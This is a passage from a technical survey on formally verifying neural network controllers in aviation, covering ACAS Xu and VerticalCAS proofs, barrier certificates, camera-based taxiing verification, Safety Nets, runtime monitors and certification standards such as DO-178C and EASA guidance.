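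The six "unsafe" results are consistent with the 2019 proof that VerticalCAS is safe with a level intruder. Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed smaller networks, with 125 units instead of 270, and followed encounters from the start, so they considered only states that those networks could reach. Teuber and colleagues checked every state in the invariant, including some that may never occur when the network has been in control from the start. Their envelope also requires each advisory to be safe on its own, so some of the regions reported as unsafe may contain advisories that a later one would correct.

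An exhaustive check can still find unsafe behavior that tests miss. Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which were extremely rare in the simulation's random wind.

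### Learning the proof as well

Without an envelope from earlier research, developers can train a second network to serve as the proof. It computes a certificate, a function $W$ of the state that marks out a safe set, namely all states with $W(x) \ge 0$. For a controller that acts in steps, the certificate must meet two conditions:

$$W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ is safe}, \qquad\qquad W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; W(x') \ge 0,$$

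where $x'$ is the next state under the controller. By the first condition, the set contains no unsafe state. By the second, the system never leaves the set. Together they give safety for unlimited time, by the same induction as before.

Such a function is called a barrier function. The cruise control invariant is an example constructed by hand, with $W = 2Bp - v^2$. Under full braking, $W$ changes at the rate $2Bv - 2vB = 0$, so it stays above zero if it starts above zero.

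For systems in continuous time, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a condition on the rate of change. In its simplest form, it is

$$\dot W + \alpha W \ge 0, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

$W$ may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never crosses zero. In a *control* barrier function, this condition only has to hold for some available action. The certificate then proves only that a safe action exists, so another component has to make sure the controller takes it.

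A Lyapunov function proves that a system is stable, meaning it settles at a target state. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. Engineers have usually built these functions by hand from physical quantities such as energy, according to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025).

Training can make a network meet the conditions at millions of sample points, but the proof requires them to hold everywhere. Developers therefore use a verifier to search for a state that breaks a condition, add that state to the training data, and retrain the network. They repeat this until the verifier proves that no such state exists.

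*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes three obstacles. Counterexamples become very sparse as the number of state variables grows, so they are hard to find. Verification time typically grows exponentially with that number, and a fairly small network for a system with four state variables could take more than two hours to verify. The safe set also tends to shrink during training, because a smaller set satisfies the conditions more easily. In some experiments it vanished, leaving an empty set that met both conditions but was useless. Yang, Hu and colleagues counter this by rewarding the network for including safe states from which the system enters the set in one step.

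### How many state variables

Most earlier methods handled fewer than four state variables. Two studies had reached six, for a humanoid and a quadrotor, but training took hours and the safe sets were small. Yang and colleagues obtained verified certificates for nine control tasks with two to six variables, and these became the cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP. The benchmark's properties cover the whole bounded state space, whereas most competition properties cover a small region around one input.

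The LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns the stability of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Each property covers a ring of states between two values of the Lyapunov function. Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Tool | cersyve: proved | cersyve: counterexamples | LSNC-ReLU: proved | LSNC-ReLU: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
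| vibecheck | 6 | 6 | 68 | 12 |
| NeuralSAT | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| PyRAT | 5 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| CORA | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| NNV | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

PyRAT solved every ACAS Xu property but could not prove a single one about stability.

Vertovec and colleagues verified larger certificate networks by replacing SMT solvers with CROWN-style linear bounds, extended to the network's gradient. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses a GPU to speed up branch and bound and tests the method on six systems, but reports that the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of state variables. For large groups of similar machines, *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each robot or vehicle a certificate that depends on its neighbors, and reuses certificates between systems with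 the same structure. This avoids one huge state space, but it works only if the system divides into such parts.

### What each route costs

Building an envelope takes expert work, as it did for the ACAS X safe regions, but developers can reuse the envelope every time they retrain the network. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) computes envelopes from reachable sets to reduce the manual work. The program computes motion over only a short period, and a proof in differential dynamic logic extends the result to unlimited time.

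Learning a certificate takes less insight into the system, but the training may fail or leave a safe set too small to be useful. If the certificate depends on a particular controller, developers have to verify it again whenever that controller changes. VerSAILLE is the better choice for a controller like VerticalCAS, where a good envelope already exists. Even then, the network may fail the check. Teuber and colleagues name the shortage of networks that are safe for unlimited time as the main obstacle to further case studies.

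Both kinds of proof hold only for the model of motion they use. The cruise control proof assumes that the car in front never brakes. In LSNC-ReLU, a small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so a proof applies to the real equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. *Hyperlyve* (2026) avoids the need for this bound by proving stability for the exact nonlinear equations, though these are still a model of the physical machine.

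In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a highway-driving case. They proved an envelope for a single lane in which the other car may brake and accelerate, and the controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary. The case study's organizers had supplied a written specification and a simulator for training, but the two were inconsistent. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer tried to fix the inconsistencies and trained two networks in the simulator, but still found numerous counterexamples in both. If the simulator allows an action that is unsafe in the model, a network can learn that action even though the envelope forbids it.

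## Other aviation cases: camera steering, engine wear and landing

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers, each with a known minimum and maximum. Engineers also want to use neural networks whose input is a camera image or a long record of sensor readings. Many of the same verifiers work on these networks, but it is much harder to define which inputs a proof should cover.

### Steering by camera

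Boeing's TaxiNet is a network that helps an aircraft taxi by itself. It uses a camera image to estimate the crosstrack error (the distance from the centerline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centerline). A simple controller then steers according to these estimates. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a version with 24 layers, five of them convolutional. The industry partner supplied two safety requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centerline, and its heading error must never exceed 35 degrees, because the aircraft would then be hard to maneuver.

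Both requirements concern the aircraft's position and heading, but the network receives pixels. A proof therefore requires knowing which images the camera can produce in each position. No formula gives this set, because the same position looks different in sunshine, at dusk or with skid marks on the ground. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for modeling the range of images a real system might encounter.

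Covering every possible image does not work either. Even a tiny grayscale image of 8 × 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. The network may steer badly on static, but such a counterexample would not matter in practice. There are also far too many cases to check. A grid with 128 steps per variable has 16,384 cells for two state variables, but about $5 \times 10^{269}$ cells for 128 pixels.

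Image verifiers usually take a real image and let every pixel vary by a small amount. This covers sensor noise, but not a shadow across the runway, which changes many pixels by a large amount.

### A generative network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network. They studied a smaller controller for the same kind of task. It steers a Cessna 208B down a runway at 5 m/s using 8 × 16 images from a flight simulator.

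The second network is the generator of a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Here the generator receives the crosstrack position $p$, the heading error $\theta$ and two extra numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. These latent variables represent whatever else changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centerline is in view. Joining the generator to the controller gives one network with four inputs instead of 128:

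$$(p, \theta, z_1, z_2) \;\to\; \text{image} \;\to\; (\hat p, \hat\theta) \;\to\; \phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta.$$

The hats mark the controller's estimates, and $\phi$ is the steering angle. If the aircraft is 5 m from the centerline and parallel to it, correct estimates give a steering angle of 3.7 degrees back toward the centerline. The aircraft then turns at about 3.7 degrees per second.

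The training data were 10,000 simulator images from a 200 m stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional GAN, which produced realistic images but did not suit most verifiers. They then trained a plain ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. When they instead trained the ReLU network directly against the discriminator, it produced only views that fall between the dashes of the centerline, so a proof based on it would have left out much of the runway.

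The rest of the method resembles the cell-by-cell analysis of VerticalCAS. Katz and colleagues divided positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each covering about 17 cm of position and half a degree of heading. For each cell, a verifier based on zonotopes computed the smallest and largest steering angles over all positions and headings in the cell and all latent values.

They obtained two results:

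- The aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges, 10 m either side of the center, with a reasonably small heading error. The analysis was inconclusive for starting points near an edge with the aircraft pointing outward.
- From any starting point on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the reachable set shrinks to a small region near the center within 16 seconds and then stops changing. The aircraft therefore stays there for all later time.

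Some of the inconclusive cells are probably real failures. Even with perfect estimates, an aircraft that starts on the edge and points 10 degrees outward goes about 0.4 m over before it turns back. The grid for the second result extends 1 m beyond each edge, which leaves room for this overshoot.

### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure how well a generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each one. They used Euclidean distance, in which changing one pixel from white to black counts as 1. A generator's recall is the share of training images that have a generated image within a chosen distance. The imitation-trained generator had clearly better recall than the one that missed the dashes.

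Good recall doesn't extend the proof to camera images, however. The controller might respond differently to a camera image than to a generated one close to it. The comparison also uses the training images, so it gives no information about another runway, rain or night. Katz and colleagues also restricted both latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because the generator produced strange artifacts when either was near its limits of −1 and 1. This removed 36% of the latent space from the proof, but they report that it barely affected recall.

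Computation is no longer the main difficulty. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark built from this combined network, with 60 properties that test whether the output stays within a margin of a simpler linear model. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools solved all 60. The network has about 203,000 parameters, but the tools had to explore only four inputs, and even SobolBox, which relies on samples, solved every instance. None of the tools can check whether the generator's images resemble the camera's.

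### Searching for failures with noise

The controller in this proof came from a 2020 study by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer. They tested it with adaptive stress testing, which researchers also used to search for likely failures in ACAS X. They found sequences of image noise that made the controller steer the aircraft off the runway.

The two results are compatible because the proof used a generator that reproduces clean simulator images, while the search added noise to those images. A developer who had only the proof might think that the controller was safe. The search alone does not show whether the controller works without noise. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that covers both the variation among clean images and the added noise.

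In ordinary simulations from nine starting positions, the aircraft stayed on the runway and approached the center every time, with both simulator images and generated ones. This supports using the generator.

### A probabilistic summary of perception errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) instead removes images from the analysis by replacing the camera and the perception network with a table of probabilities. For each range of true positions, the table gives the probability of each estimate. Analysts obtain these probabilities by running the network on labeled images and counting its errors.

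In a hypothetical example, 1,000 test images show the aircraft left of center, and the network estimates "left" for 950 of them, "center" for 40 and "right" for 10. In the model, an aircraft on the left receives these estimates with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Probabilistic model checking can combine the table of these probabilities with the controller and the aircraft's motion to compute the chance of leaving the taxiway. The table's size depends on the number of possible estimates rather than on the network's parameters, so the method works for a network of any size.

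The counts give only an estimate of the true error rate. Ten errors in 1,000 images are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%, at 95% confidence, so the study also computes confidence intervals. It further reduces the risk with run-time guards, which are rules that detect inputs on which the network's output may be unreliable.

More seriously, a table of this kind treats successive errors as independent. In the example, the chance of three "right" estimates in a row would be one in a million. But if a shadow causes the first error, it will probably still be there in the next image, and the true chance could be close to 1%. Three consecutive errors are also much more dangerous than three separate ones, because the aircraft keeps steering the wrong way.

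The table also depends on the images used to build it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reports that TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. If the error rate were 1% by day and 21% at night, a table built from equal numbers of day and night images would give 11%, which is too high for day and too low for night. The paper therefore extends the method by treating such conditions as separate scenarios.

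*Assumption Generation* starts from the worst case, in which the network's estimates can be completely wrong, and derives the conditions that the estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. The guarantee does not depend on test images, but it applies only while the estimates meet those conditions, and someone still has to show that they do.

### Predicting the remaining life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied a less dangerous application in ForMuLA, a joint project that published its report in April 2023. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of that report, the network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate to decide when to replace a part.

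The input is a window of sensor readings taken at successive times. Collins also released a version of the problem as a benchmark, with three convolutional networks that have 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, express two general requirements as properties:

- **Stability.** A small change in the readings must not change the estimate by much. If $f(x)$ is the estimated life for readings $x$, then $|f(x') - f(x)|$ must stay below a limit for all readings $x'$ close to $x$. (In control theory, stability has a different meaning.)
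- **Monotonicity.** If the readings shift in the direction of more wear, the estimated life must not increase.

A third kind of property in the benchmark requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever certain readings lie in given ranges.

The first two requirements should hold for all possible readings, but that is too much to check. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) instead checks them around individual points from the test data. It first computes bounds on the output. If the bounds are too loose to prove the requirement, it searches for a counterexample by simulation.

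Local checks can miss violations of monotonicity even close to a test point, because they compare nearby estimates only with the estimate at that point. Suppose the estimate is 50 hours at the test point, then falls to 40 and rises to 45 as wear increases. It stays below 50, so the check passes, even though the rise from 40 to 45 violates monotonicity. Kirov and colleagues left it to future work to determine how well the local properties represent the global ones.

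The regions are also small in most directions. In the benchmark's stability properties, 2 to 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% and the others stay fixed. Even 16 is only 4% of the smallest network's inputs. The monotonicity properties shift the readings by 5% to 20%.

Current tools solve this benchmark easily. In the 2026 competition, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17, with an average time limit of just under six minutes per instance. CORA also proved 45 but found no counterexamples. These results do not contradict EASA's 2023 conclusion that formal methods needed further work on scalability, because the benchmark's networks are small and few inputs vary at once.

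A person has to judge whether each of the 17 counterexamples is an error, as with some of those for ACAS Xu, because a different estimate may be correct when a vibration reading changes by 40%. The properties also don't establish that the estimates are accurate, since a network that always predicted 500 hours would pass every stability and monotonicity check.

This application has an advantage over steering because the estimate does not immediately change the next sensor reading, so small errors cannot build up through a fast feedback loop. There is also time to catch a mistake at the next inspection.

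### Landing

Monotonicity matters more directly when an aircraft has to stop on a runway. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) analyzed a network that estimates braking distance. The estimate should increase with speed because, other things being equal, a faster aircraft needs more distance to stop. If the network estimated a shorter distance at a higher speed, the crew might attempt a landing with too little runway to stop. Ducoffe and colleagues present the analysis as evidence that could support certification.

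In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a presentation from Collins Aerospace, Cofer (2023) classes visual landing, which uses a camera to find the runway, as a perception-based system. He considers these systems the hardest to verify because they are large and their requirements are difficult to write. He proposes that the first neural networks in highly critical functions should have only a few well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images.

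Two benchmarks from the 2026 competition illustrate the difficulty, although neither involves a runway. One concerns an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects it recognizes. The benchmark's properties require that, under small changes to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence. This would not be enough for a landing system, which must also locate the runway precisely.

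The other benchmark, MetaRoom, covers verifying image classifiers when the camera moves. In place of the missing formula for the images, a program uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of an indoor scene to calculate what the camera would see from each position. Three tools solved 99 of the 100 instances and proved 93 of them. But the permitted movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm forward or backward, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

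An aircraft on approach at 60 m/s travels 0.01 mm in less than a fifth of a microsecond. Covering one meter of forward movement would take 50,000 such proofs. Sideways movement, vertical movement and three angles of rotation would each multiply that number. Even then, the proofs would apply only to the lighting and surfaces in the scan.

### Why collision avoidance is easier

| Case | Inputs | Where the specification comes from | What the guarantee covers |
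|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS and ACAS Xu | 3 to 5 numbers | Definition of an NMAC and equations of motion | Whole encounters, for VerticalCAS without a time limit, under narrow assumptions |
| Camera steering with a generator | 128 pixels, replaced by 4 numbers | Runway edges and equations of motion; images learned from a simulator | Steering without a time limit, for generated images only |
| Camera steering with a probability table | Ranges of true position | Taxiway limits; error rates counted on test images | A probability of failure, for conditions like those in the test images |
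| Bearing life | 400 to 800 readings, of which 2 to 16 vary in stability properties | Expectations about wear and tolerances chosen by engineers | Single estimates close to test points |
| Moving indoor camera | 5,376 pixel values | Correct label and a three-dimensional scan | Single images, for movements of about 0.01 mm |

Collision avoidance controllers have few inputs, and nearly every combination of them describes a possible encounter. A verifier can therefore search the whole input range without separating realistic inputs from noise.

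Its requirements are also easy to state in terms of those inputs. Cofer reports that Liu, Cofer and Osipychev used the verifier Marabou to check a Boeing collision-avoidance network. The network always turned the ownship away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An engineer can understand both findings immediately. In contrast, "the image shows a runway" has no comparable definition in terms of pixels.

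The guarantee can be stronger for collision avoidance because equations of motion connect each advisory directly to the network's next input. For a camera, those equations give only the aircraft's next position, and a generator or a table has to map that position to an image. Cofer also points out that simple functions such as ACAS Xu do not strictly need machine learning, which mainly saves memory or computing time. A collision-avoidance network can therefore be compared with the table it replaced, but a network that uses a runway camera has no such table.

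Part of this advantage comes from leaving the sensors and tracking software outside the system being analyzed. They produce the five numbers, and most of the collision-avoidance proofs assume that those numbers are exact. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed an error of up to 5% in the intruder's position, their proof for HorizontalCAS failed.

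## Hybrid controllers and what regulators ask for

Developers can retrain a network after each counterexample, but they may never get one that passes every check. They can also accept that the network makes errors and add simple components that catch them. A Safety Net gives the table's advisory wherever the network disagrees with the table. A runtime monitor replaces any advisory that falls outside a region proved safe.

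### Safety Nets checked box by box

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) introduces the first Safety Net for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. The controller contains the networks, a small extract of the original table and a check module. It uses the extract when the check module finds that the current state lies in a region where the developers could not confirm that the network agrees with the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

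To find these regions, they divided the input space into boxes with the table's cutpoints at the corners. A network passes the check on a box $B$ if

$$\text{advisories}_{\text{network}}(B) \subseteq \text{advisories}_{\text{table}}(B).$$

The left-hand side contains every advisory the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right-hand side contains the table's advisories at the corners.

DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds much as CROWN does, took about 15 minutes to check all the boxes. It quickly settled those where the advisories have very different scores. The researchers ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the undecided boxes, which took another 48 to 63 hours depending on the network design. Most of the difficult boxes were in areas where the system orders a turn. Any box that still failed went into the Safety Net. In the two designs the researchers selected,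 the networks alone agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

If a box passes, the guarantee holds at every real-valued input in it, not just at its corners. The guarantee is weaker when the corners have different table advisories. If one corner has "strong left" and another has "strong right", the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box, even "strong right" next to the "strong left" corner. About 13% of the boxes, roughly 40,000, have more than one table advisory.

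The study covered 304,000 boxes because it fixed τ at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 ft/s and the intruder's at 414 ft/s. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft receive similar advisories, but they do not prove that this always holds. If both speeds vary, they count about 36.8 billion boxes. The exact solvers would need more than 600 years to check them on the same hardware, although current verifiers are much faster.

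### Safety Nets checked at every grid point

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues published Safety Nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, with their code. They ran each network on every grid point of its table, which did not require a verifier, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

They first compared networks of many shapes. Those with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units each worked best, and larger networks gave little further improvement. Overfitting was not a problem here because the training data contained every grid point.

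| System | Networks | Table extract | Total | Grid points the networks get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% |
| VerticalCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% |

Both would fit in the 512 MB of a current flight management computer. Each advisory took less than 0.1 ms to compute on a workstation, and the system needs only one per second.

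The storage for one of the nine VerticalCAS subsystems shows why the table extract dominates. The subsystem has

$$65 \times 39 \times 39 \times 41 = 4{,}053{,}465$$

grid points. If the network is wrong on 2.23% of them, the extract needs about 90,400 entries. Each takes about 280 bytes in the search structure that the researchers used, so the extract takes 25.3 MB, or 24 MiB. The network has only 41,809 parameters and takes 0.16 MiB. Nine such subsystems come to about 219 MiB, close to the published total.

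Most of the 280 bytes is overhead. An entry needs only 17 bytes, 4 for each of the four coordinates and one for the advisory. With this format, the extract for one subsystem would shrink to 1.5 MiB and all of VerticalCAS to about 15 MiB, though Christensen and colleagues estimate 20 MiB.

These savings look less impressive next to a simple array with one byte per grid point, which would hold the same information because this Safety Net stores only advisories, not scores. The array would take about 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, less than a sixth of the size of the published Safety Net, and about 2 MiB for HorizontalCAS, less than half the published size. The study instead compares its compressed versions of these small systems with the uncompressed version of a much larger one, full ACAS X, which needs 4 GiB. That comparison gives a reduction of almost a thousandfold for HorizontalCAS.

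The method could still save memory for larger tables, because a network's size need not grow in proportion to the number of grid points. With 17-byte entries, the extract is smaller than the one-byte array if the network is wrong on fewer than one point in 17. Nobody has shown that a small network can be that accurate on full ACAS Xu, which has an estimated 1.2 billion states per subsystem. Christensen and colleagues expect a Safety Net for the production system to be considerably larger than theirs.

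Each network was trained to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others, rather than the advisories' scores, which reduced errors by at least a factor of ten in smaller networks. But ACAS Xu combines scores when its sensor readings fit several possible states or when there are several intruders. This Safety Net cannot supply those scores, so it could not simply replace the table in the full system.

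### Agreement with the table and safety in flight

The German system rounds each input to the nearest grid point before using either the extract or the network. It is therefore guaranteed, for every state within the grid's range, to agree with a table that uses nearest-neighbor lookup. The original vertical table interpolates instead, so it can issue an advisory that is not the best one at any corner of a cell, like "do not descend" in the earlier example. With rounding, the system would never issue that advisory there. Christensen and colleagues leave an extension from points to whole regions for future work.

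Unlike most verifiers, a point-by-point check runs the network with its actual floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the result if the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs. Developers would have to repeat the check on that computer to be sure that it does.

Neither kind of agreement guarantees safety, because the table can be wrong. Jeannin and colleagues found billions of cutpoints in run 13 of ACAS Xa where the table's advisory failed their safety condition and another advisory would have passed. A perfect Safety Net would reproduce all of these faulty advisories, including the "do not climb" advisory that causes a near mid-air collision (NMAC). It could also remove accidental improvements the network makes on the table, since the first ACAS Xu network had fewer NMACs in simulation than its table.

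Damour and colleagues treat the table as the requirement because aviation authorities have accepted the standard that contains it. But they did not consider agreement with the table sufficient, so they also simulated whole encounters to compare the hybrid controller's behavior with the table's.

### How ModelPlex derives a monitor

A monitor needs a proved model of the motion, but it does not need a trustworthy table. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive a monitor from a proof in differential dynamic logic. VerSAILLE, the method for proving networks safe over unbounded time, uses the same monitor formulas offline.

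Their example is a water tank with level $x$ and maximum level $m$. At least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller chooses the flow $f$ into the tank, where a negative flow drains it. The proof shows that the tank never overflows if

$$-1 \le f \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}.$$

For instance, if the tank holds at most 10 liters and contains 9.5, and the controller acts every second, the flow may be at most 0.5 liters per second.

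An obvious monitor would check that $x \le m$, but by the time this check fails, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex instead checks whether the proved model could have produced what the system just did. Write $x^+$, $f^+$ and $t^+$ for the new level, the chosen flow and the time since the last decision, and $\alpha$ for one pass through the model. The question is whether

$$\langle \alpha \rangle\,(x = x^+ \wedge f = f^+ \wedge t = t^+)$$

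is true. The angle brackets mean that at least one run of $\alpha$ ends in the stated condition, whereas the square brackets in the safety proofs cover every run.

A computer cannot easily answer this question during operation, because $\alpha$ contains arbitrary choices and a differential equation. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore simplifies it in advance:

1. It replaces the endless control loop with a single pass, which the monitor will check again after every cycle.
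2. It turns "choose any flow" into "there is a flow such that", and fills in the flow that the controller chose.
3. It replaces the differential equation with its solution, $x + ft$.
4. It eliminates the remaining "at every moment", which leaves only arithmetic.

The result for the tank is

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \qquad x^+ = x + f^+ t^+, \qquad x \ge 0, \qquad x^+ \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

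The slow logical reasoning happens once, before the system operates. During operation, evaluating the formula takes time proportional to its length. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate it with interval arithmetic, so rounding can make the monitor too cautious but not too permissive.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, which act at different moments:

- **A controller monitor** checks a decision before it takes effect. In the example, it would reject a flow of 0.8.
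- **A model monitor** checks the measurements afterwards. If the controller chose a flow of 0.3 for one second and the level reads 9.9 instead of 9.8, the model does not explain what happened. A valve may have failed. (A practical model allows for some sensor error, or the alarm would sound constantly.)
- **A prediction monitor** allows for limited disturbances before the next decision. If the real flow can exceed the chosen one by 0.1, it permits at most 0.4.

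Mitsch and Platzer proved that if the system starts in a permitted state and every later measurement passes the model monitor, every measured state is safe. The result applies to the run in progress and does not cover how often the monitor will have to intervene.

### What the fallback must guarantee

When a monitor rejects a decision, a fallback controller takes over. The fallback must be proved safe from every state in which this switch can occur. The monitor must also trigger the switch early enough for the fallback to work, and the system's real motion must stay within a known distance of the motion the model predicts. Without such a limit, no one can guarantee that the fallback will keep the system safe.

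Jeannin and colleagues suggested a monitor of this kind for ACAS X. It would check the table's final advisory against the safe regions and replace an unsafe advisory with a safe one. They considered this approach conceptually clean, with strong guarantees whenever the model's assumptions hold, but it would add another decision-making component to the system.

The monitor must overrule the controller while the fallback is still safe. For two level aircraft closing head-on at 1,000 ft/s, "climb at 1,500 ft/min" was safe only beyond a range of about 6,050 ft, even with a pilot who reacts at once. If this climb is the fallback and the system decides once a second, the monitor has to overrule "clear of conflict" at about 7,050 ft, because one second later the climb may come too late. If the pilot responds more slowly, the monitor must act at a greater range. The monitor also needs at least one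 safe advisory to switch to.

A monitor can also intervene too often. One based on the strict safe regions would reject many advisories that a later advisory could correct. Using the weaker "safeable" condition instead would make the monitor override the table in far fewer states.

If the intruder turns, a model monitor can detect that the straight-line assumption has failed. But the safety proof for the replacement advisory relies on the same assumption, so detecting the turn does not restore the guarantee.

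The monitor's code can also contain errors. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proof from the model to the executable program and reports tests of the resulting controllers and monitors on robots. The guarantee still depends on the physical environment matching the model, which the monitors check during operation.

### DO-178C and formal proof

The main standard for software on civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It assigns software to levels from A to E according to the worst effect of a failure, with A for catastrophic failures. Developers must trace requirements to code and tests and, at the higher levels, show that the tests cover the code's structure, but they do not have to provide formal proof.

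The DO-333 supplement allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and the developers must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the processor. If proofs replace tests, developers must also show that the proofs cover every requirement and that the set of requirements is complete.

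Completeness is the difficult condition for a learned controller to meet. The ten Reluplex properties cover small parts of the ACAS Xu input space, and Damour and colleagues judged them insufficient for certification. A Safety Net is appealing largely because the table, if used as the requirement, specifies an advisory for every grid point, and developers can check them all.

Developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it themselves must also qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, which has five levels. The strictest, TQL-1, is for tools whose output becomes part of the most critical flight software and could introduce an error. A verifier can miss an error but cannot introduce one, so it normally falls under TQL-5, the least strict. It moves up to TQL-4 if developers of level A or B software also use its results to justify skipping other work.

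Even the lower levels require evidence that the tool does what its users rely on it to do. Several leading network verifiers had soundness bugs that benchmarks exposed only recently. If a verifier produces a certificate for each proof, developers could qualify the much simpler program that checks the certificate instead of the verifier itself. A Safety Net that covers only grid points needs just a program that compares two advisories at each point.

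### A machine-learning standard that is still a draft

DO-178C assumes that people specify software's behavior as requirements and then write code to meet them. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to deal with systems that learn their behavior from data. The committee's gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines why the existing standards are not reliable enough for such systems. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some machine-learning systems, including one that reads runway signs, into the conventional process up to level C, but that the standard verification methods are insufficient at higher levels.

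The committee's new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE, though older papers call it AS6983. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) describes the machine learning development process at the core of the standard.

The target date for publishing the standard has slipped repeatedly. An earlier version of EUROCAE's working group page gave 31 December 2025, and slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented at an FAA meeting in August 2025 gave June 2026. EUROCAE's current page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. As of early December 2026, applicants therefore have no finished industry standard for machine learning to follow.

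*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies the objectives expected in the final text to ACAS Xu through an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. Such work may need revision when that text appears.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA has published more detailed guidance than the joint committee. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them. In the usual V-shaped process, developers work down from requirements to code and back up through tests. The concept paper adds a second V for learning, which makes the process W-shaped. Developers prepare the data, train the model and verify it, then implement it for the target computer and verify that version separately.

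The concept paper sets numbered objectives for each stage. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net meets several of them:

| Objective | What developers must provide | What the Safety Net offers |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Measurable bounds on how well the network generalizes | No uncorrected disagreement at any grid point |
| LM-10 and IMP-11 | Verification against requirements, for the trained model and the implemented one | Comparison with the table at every grid point |
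| LM-12 | Evidence of stability across the whole operating range | All grid points, including extreme cases |
| LM-13 | Evidence of robustness in adverse conditions | All grid points, plus range checks that reject inputs outside the grid |

This is the paper's interpretation, not a decision by EASA. The argument is strongest for LM-10, because no comparison with the table can be more thorough than checking every grid point. It is weaker for stability. A table that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" at neighboring points would pass the same comparison, even though a small change in the input would reverse the advisory.

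The guidance does not require formal proof either. For robustness (LM-13), it cites formal methods as a promising way to comply, but developers may use other evidence.

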